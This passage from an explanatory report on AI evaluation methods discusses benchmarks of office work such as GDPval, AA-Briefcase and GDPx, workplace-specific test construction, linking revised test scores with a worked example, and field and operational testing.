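OpenAI followed many of these steps when it built *GDPval*, a benchmark of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose 44 occupations within them that have high total wages and tasks that are at least 60% digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each one.

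For 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, other professionals compared unlabeled work from the AI and the human expert. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. By December 2025, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9%.

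A win rate doesn't show how much of the work was good enough to use, because the graders only chose the better of two products, and both or neither may have been acceptable. An employer has to decide whether to accept the one product they receive.

This grading also takes a lot of time. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model required about a year of full-time work. OpenAI therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

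GDPval differs from practice mainly in giving the model one complete request and accepting one product in return. In a real office, people often have to work out what a client or manager wants. Models performed worse when the researchers gave them less context, so complete requests probably make AI look better than it would at work. The lack of feedback may make it look worse. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, and a manager's comment might have helped too. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

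### More realistic successors

OpenAI published the 220 graded tasks, and Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA, an automatically graded version described in systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models. The index's largest test of office work is now the company's own AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on projects that would last several weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of files.

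AA-Briefcase reduces the conditions error but may increase the task-mix error. The benchmark has 91 tasks in only four scenarios, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, while GDPval covers 44 occupations. A realistic project takes so much work to build that evaluators can make only a few.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes another successor, APEX-Agents, which uses tasks lasting several hours in banking, law and consulting, with real office software. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject how GDPval chooses tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where powerful models are worth their price, so they test fields such as chip design and cybersecurity but leave out government and real estate.

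| Benchmark | What it tests | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single requests in 44 occupations | 70.9% win rate against professionals (December 2025) |
| AA-Briefcase | Linked tasks in four long projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1812 (October 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks of several hours in three professions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Best model scored 12% (early November 2026) |

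These results can't be ranked against each other. An Elo rating, for example, comes from comparisons between models, so it shows which model is ahead but not whether a client would accept its work. The disagreement about which fields to include is easier to resolve, because the right mix depends on the claim being made. GDPx is suited to tracking the most capable models in lucrative fields, but its 12% figure would be a poor estimate of how much ordinary office work AI can do.

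### Building and checking tests for one workplace

An organization that wants to test AI on its own work may have neither OpenAI's budget nor a suitable benchmark. The method that Truong and colleagues tested with school social workers is designed to save experts' time. Experts fill in a template describing who will use the AI, what it should be able to do, what every request contains, and what varies between requests. A language model then writes test prompts from the template.

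To check the method, six social workers each read five prompts from the template and five from a simpler method that gave the model only a two-sentence description and three examples. Five of the six preferred the template's prompts. The simpler method often produced prompts about isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag. These incidents happen, but one social worker would look for a wider pattern before consulting a chatbot. A realistic test therefore has to use problems that people both have and would bring to an AI.

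The template also improved coverage slightly. In 100 prompts, it covered 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the simpler method. Three of the six social workers had helped to refine the template, which may have made them favour its results. An automatic measure of writing style did not detect the improvement that the social workers saw, so it could not have replaced them.

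An organization can also check whether suitable questions already exist. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool covering about 70,000 questions from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and a language model writes three sample questions about it. The tool finds the existing questions most similar to these samples, and another model removes those that are clearly off topic. The whole search takes about five seconds.

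Ten language-technology practitioners scored the results, giving 1 for a relevant question and 0.5 for a partly relevant one. Their average was 0.70 for tasks that practitioners had made up. The automatic judge's average was similar for those tasks, but far too high for tasks that already had a dedicated benchmark, at 0.88 compared with the practitioners' 0.58.

The tool revealed large gaps in coverage. When the researchers searched for questions about writing Python functions, the automatic judge rated 86.7% of the results relevant. For Go, another widely used programming language, the figure was 10%, so a company that programs in Go would learn little from a high overall coding score. Model rankings can also change with the question format, even within one subject. Some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came almost last when they had to complete passages about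 it.

Diddee and colleagues can search only published questions. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private questions or answers, which protects against leaks but stops users from checking whether the test fits their work. Publishing a sample partly solves this problem. For one knowledge test, the company released a set of questions adjusted so that models perform about the same on it as on the private set.

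### Changing a test without losing the trend

To link a revised test to the old one, evaluators can run both on the same models for a period and estimate how the scores correspond. In an invented example, three models take both tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | New score predicted by the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 33 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 51 | 50 |

The simplest link is a straight line. The old scores average 60 and the new ones 35. To find the slope, multiply each model's distance from the old average by its distance from the new one, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances from the old average:

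slope = [(−10)(−14) + (0)(−2) + (10)(16)] / (100 + 0 + 100) = 300 / 200 = 1.5

The line has to pass through both averages, so

new score = 1.5 × old score − 55

A later model, D, takes only the new test and scores 65, which is equivalent to (65 + 55) / 1.5 = 80 on the old test. If the evaluator had continued the old chart with the new scores, D's 65 would have looked like a decline from C's 70, although D beat C by 14 points on the new test.

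This estimate already goes beyond the data behind the link, since none of the three models scored above 70 on the old test. Near the top of the scale, the line converts a new score of 98 to an impossible 102 out of 100. A curve that flattens near 0 and 100 avoids this, but a saturated test doesn't show the differences between models, as Ho, Denain and colleagues point out, and no curve can recover them. Evaluators therefore have to start running both versions before the old one is saturated.

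With many benchmarks and models, researchers can estimate all the links together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this approach to track progress over time. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows how many questions are faulty, so that the highest achievable score counts as one. If 20% of a test's questions were impossible to answer correctly, a raw score of 60% would become 75%.

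A link also fails if the two tests measure different abilities. Suppose B had scored 51 on the new test and C had scored 33. No rising line or curve could turn old scores into new ones, because the model with the higher old score would have the lower new score. This is a serious risk when evaluators change the format, for example by adding tools that some models use much better than others.

Even an unchanged ranking doesn't guarantee a sound trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI falls after adjusting for quality. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out benchmarks with suspected leaks hardly changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it moved the estimate by 0.49 log points a year. The estimate moved because it depends on the distances between models, which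 changed even though the order hardly did.

When Artificial Analysis switched to the fifth version of its index, the gap between the best model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Anyone who combined scores from the two versions into one series might conclude that open models had suddenly fallen behind. For this reason, Raschka records the date and checks the index version when republishing the scores. Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

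Linking scores doesn't make the old test valid. If a guns-only dogfight is a poor test of modern air combat, converting its results to the scale of a long-range test won't show how the early agents would have done with missiles. In that case it is more honest to end the old series and start a new one.

Evaluators also need to decide when to check the format against current practice, and publishing the date in advance makes the check harder to postpone. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back changes to keep its index stable during major model launches, then released an interim update because models were improving so quickly. The right interval depends on how fast the work changes. If a test covers 90% of a job and loses 1.5 percentage points of coverage a month as the job changes, it will cover 75% after ten months. A major new tool or rule should also trigger an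 earlier review.

### Testing in the field

The most direct way to keep a test realistic is to run it where people work. US law requires this for major weapons, which can't go beyond low-rate production until they have completed operational testing. Title 10 of the US Code defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by "typical military users". The law excludes assessments based only on computer modelling or simulation, so AlphaDogfight would not have qualified. It also keeps the manufacturer's staff out of the test, except in roles they would have once the weapon was in service.

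A law like this needs people to enforce it. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. The law still requires the same testing, so the order left fewer people to oversee each programme.

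In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines tests of a model, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and field tests in which people use it much as they ordinarily would. The pilot covered modest tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot. Developers take part voluntarily and can release a product despite a poor result. ARIA is therefore a way of developing methods, unlike operational testing, which is required before weapons can be bought in quantity.

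The trial in Nairobi's clinics came closer to the military standard than ARIA's pilot did, because typical clinicians used the AI with their ordinary patients.

### Why several layers can be better than the most realistic test

Realistic tests are so expensive that evaluators can run only a few, which makes the results imprecise. Suppose an evaluator has $10,000 to test an agent that succeeds at half of its real work. A simple test costs $10 per attempt, so the budget covers 1,000 attempts, but it overstates success by 10 percentage points. A fully realistic trial doesn't have this bias, but at $1,000 per attempt the evaluator can run only 10.

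| Budget | Test | Attempts | Bias | Typical chance error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Simple | 1,000 | 10 points | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| $10,000 | Realistic | 10 | 0 | 15.8 points | 15.8 points |
| $100,000 | Simple | 10,000 | 10 points | 0.5 points | 10.0 points |
| $100,000 | Realistic | 100 | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

The unrealistic test usually comes closer to the truth on the smaller budget, and the realistic trial does on the larger one. But in practice, nobody knows how biased an unrealistic test is until someone has compared it with realistic trials. A few such trials can show roughly how much to adjust its scores, at least until the work or the models change.

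Some realistic tests are also too dangerous to run. Researchers can't ask novices to make a lethal virus, which is why the biology trial used a harmless one. A hospital can't put an untested system in sole charge of patients, but it can let the system make suggestions while a doctor remains responsible. Other field trials use classified data or confidential client files, so outsiders can't check them. Evaluators can publish a simplified version of such a trial and report how closely its results match those of the secret one.

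Field conditions are hard to repeat because the patients, customers and opponents differ each time. Simulated tasks can be repeated without always using the same questions. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, wrote 19 templates for routine office tasks, such as finding total sales in a database. A program changed the values and files to make 30 versions of each, so no model could succeed by memorizing the answers. Most models went through the full set eight times. This method works best when a program can calculate the right answer to every version, which is seldom possible for advice to a client.

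For the tax agent, an evaluator could test every new model on thousands of randomized calculations, then give the promising models a smaller set of private client files with missing and conflicting records. An agent that did well could work alongside advisers in a randomized trial, and the firm could keep recording the agent's mistakes after adopting it. These layers also help explain failures. If an agent gets 95% of the calculations right but handles only 60% of the client files properly, its main weakness is probably not arithmetic. The trial could then show whether advisers notice what the agent missed.
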